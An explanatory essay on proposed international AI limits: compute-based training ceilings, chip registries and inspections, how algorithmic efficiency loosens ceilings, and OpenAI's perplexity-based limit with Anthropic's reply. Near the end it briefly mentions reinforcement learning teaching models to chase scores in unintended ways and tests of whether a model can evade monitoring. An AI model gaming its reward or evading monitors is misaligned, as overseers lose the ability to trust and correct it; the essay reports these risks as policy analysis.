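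Even the highest of these thresholds misses some leading models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He said that regulators using this threshold alone could overlook capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. The disclosure does not cover every model, and the largest may have used more.

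### Sites, inspectors and switches

Governments could start declaring sites without new technology, but small sites are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To enforce a limit of 16 chips, officials would need sales records, police powers and informants, and each government would have to want to find the chips in its own country.

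Nuclear inspectors already do comparable work. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The AI agreement would probably cover many more sites, because three eight-chip servers in one building would count as a cluster.

Metering is further off, because no one has demonstrated a working on-chip meter that counts operations. Scher and colleagues expect that hardware able to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. They hope technicians could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

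In 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave the same range for a system that approves jobs in advance. They argued that physical inspections could often substitute for technology that was not ready.

If inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, the draft agreement requires its owner to switch it off. Inspectors can check that a rack is drawing no power much more easily than they can identify its workload. But switching chips off would also stop permitted uses, such as translating documents or reading medical scans, so how much useful work is lost under the agreement depends heavily on how often inspectors have to resort to shutdowns.

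A government that left the agreement could also still use its declared chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, which would leave other countries little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered this risk and still favored keeping the chips, because destroying them would mean losing all their benefits.

### What delay makes permanent

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks which developments would leave governments unable to impose a ceiling later. Barnett considers some reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies or a state's refusal to accept inspections. It would be difficult to track down chips that had spread too widely, and governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model.

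Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte each, which fits on a portable drive. A government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, officials would have to monitor inference on small clusters as well as training on large ones.

Barnett therefore recommends acting early and conservatively, because perhaps nobody will recognize the point of no return. The argument is strongest for the register of chips, which costs relatively little and gets harder to compile every year, and weaker for an immediate ban, which would impose its full burden even if the danger turned out to be remote. Barnett also coauthored the draft agreement, so the paper is not an independent assessment of it.

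### How fast a ceiling loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed ceiling permits more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. Barnett cites three studies from 2024 to 2026 whose estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold.

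Suppose a ceiling of 10^24 takes effect when the best models need 10^26 operations, a hundred times as many. The time before a developer can match those models without exceeding the ceiling is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

| Yearly reduction in operations needed | What 10^24 operations achieve after three years, in operations at the starting efficiency | Years until the ceiling permits the starting frontier |
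|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 10^27 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 |

At the lowest rate, the ceiling still keeps developers below the starting frontier after three years. At the tenfold rate, they pass it after two. The last row assumes a 216,000-fold improvement over three years, which extrapolates a long way from a high estimate, but even one year at that rate would use up most of the margin.

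The lowest rate is probably too low for recent progress. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of general ability has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when developers began to emphasize reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate.

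The limit on unregistered clusters also becomes less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, training a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 would take about 1.1 × 10^23 operations by the end of 2027, three years after V3's release. Sixteen H100s could perform them in about 80 days, if the model and its training data fitted in their memory. If the computation needed falls tenfold a year, training such a model on the same chips would take less than three days and would not reach even the monitoring threshold.

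These rates come from an industry that is free to experiment with more and more chips. Under the draft agreement, developers could not test new methods at full scale, so progress would probably slow. The table therefore applies to a ceiling imposed without any restriction on research.

### Computing after training

A ceiling on training also excludes the operations a finished model uses to answer questions. A thousand H100s running a model perform about 10^24 operations a month, as many as the draft allows for training a new model from scratch. A developer could use them for longer reasoning, or for many attempts at each problem, and get better results from a model that complied with the ceiling.

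A model can improve a lot after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). o1 and o3 had more reinforcement learning and reasoned at length before answering. The draft would count the reinforcement learning toward its ceiling, but not the reasoning.

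Barnett suggests that inspectors might still be able to control dangerous amounts of inference, because it may require large clusters that are already monitored. That would help only if inspectors could judge what the inference was for and a small cluster could not reach the same results by running for longer.

### Lowering the ceiling

Governments could lower the ceiling as algorithms improved. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change it immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. By approving a lower ceiling, each country would be asking its own companies to give up work that had been legal.

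Lowering the limits also makes them more intrusive. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement for three years, the two governments would have to cut the ceiling from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 operations, and the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 H100s to about 0.6. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips and, before long, home computers. The US government did the opposite with supercomputers, repeatedly raising its thresholds because ordinary machines had overtaken them.

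Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on more efficient training as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions might also stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.

A ceiling can slow progress at the frontier without stopping it. The operations used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, that is roughly a 13.5-fold yearly gain. If a ceiling stopped the growth in operations, three years of better algorithms would produce the progress that would otherwise take about 15 months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the ceiling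 would slow progress less, and three years would produce what would otherwise take about 22 months.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect, because each further step in ability requires multiplying the computing power. ChinaTalk considers this reassuring for American companies that fear being overtaken. But it also means that governments would have to impose severe limits to get a long delay.

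### Limits on measured ability

A limit on a model's measured ability would not loosen as algorithms improved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on November 22, 2026, in the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, developed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on successive limits and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient.

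The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Testers take the logarithm of the probability it gave each correct token, average these logarithms over the text and reverse the sign. The result is the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent.

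OpenAI measured GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. The essay gives no figure for the first limit. Pachocki thinks developers should achieve certain things before passing it, such as a successor to current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle who would verify the results.

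Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it reflects better pretraining methods as well as larger runs. But Pachocki acknowledges that it misses gains made after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published figures, for example, measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time.

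Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

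Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue a high score in ways its developers did not intend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's objections, that laboratories could use the delay to find better training methods.

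Kaplan would combine several measures, including a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would catch gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses. Auditors based inside the companies would check the results. The disadvantage is that a developer can test a finished model only once it exists, whereas it can track loss during pretraining and stop before reaching a limit. The score also depends on how much computing power the testers let the model use for each answer.

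OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.
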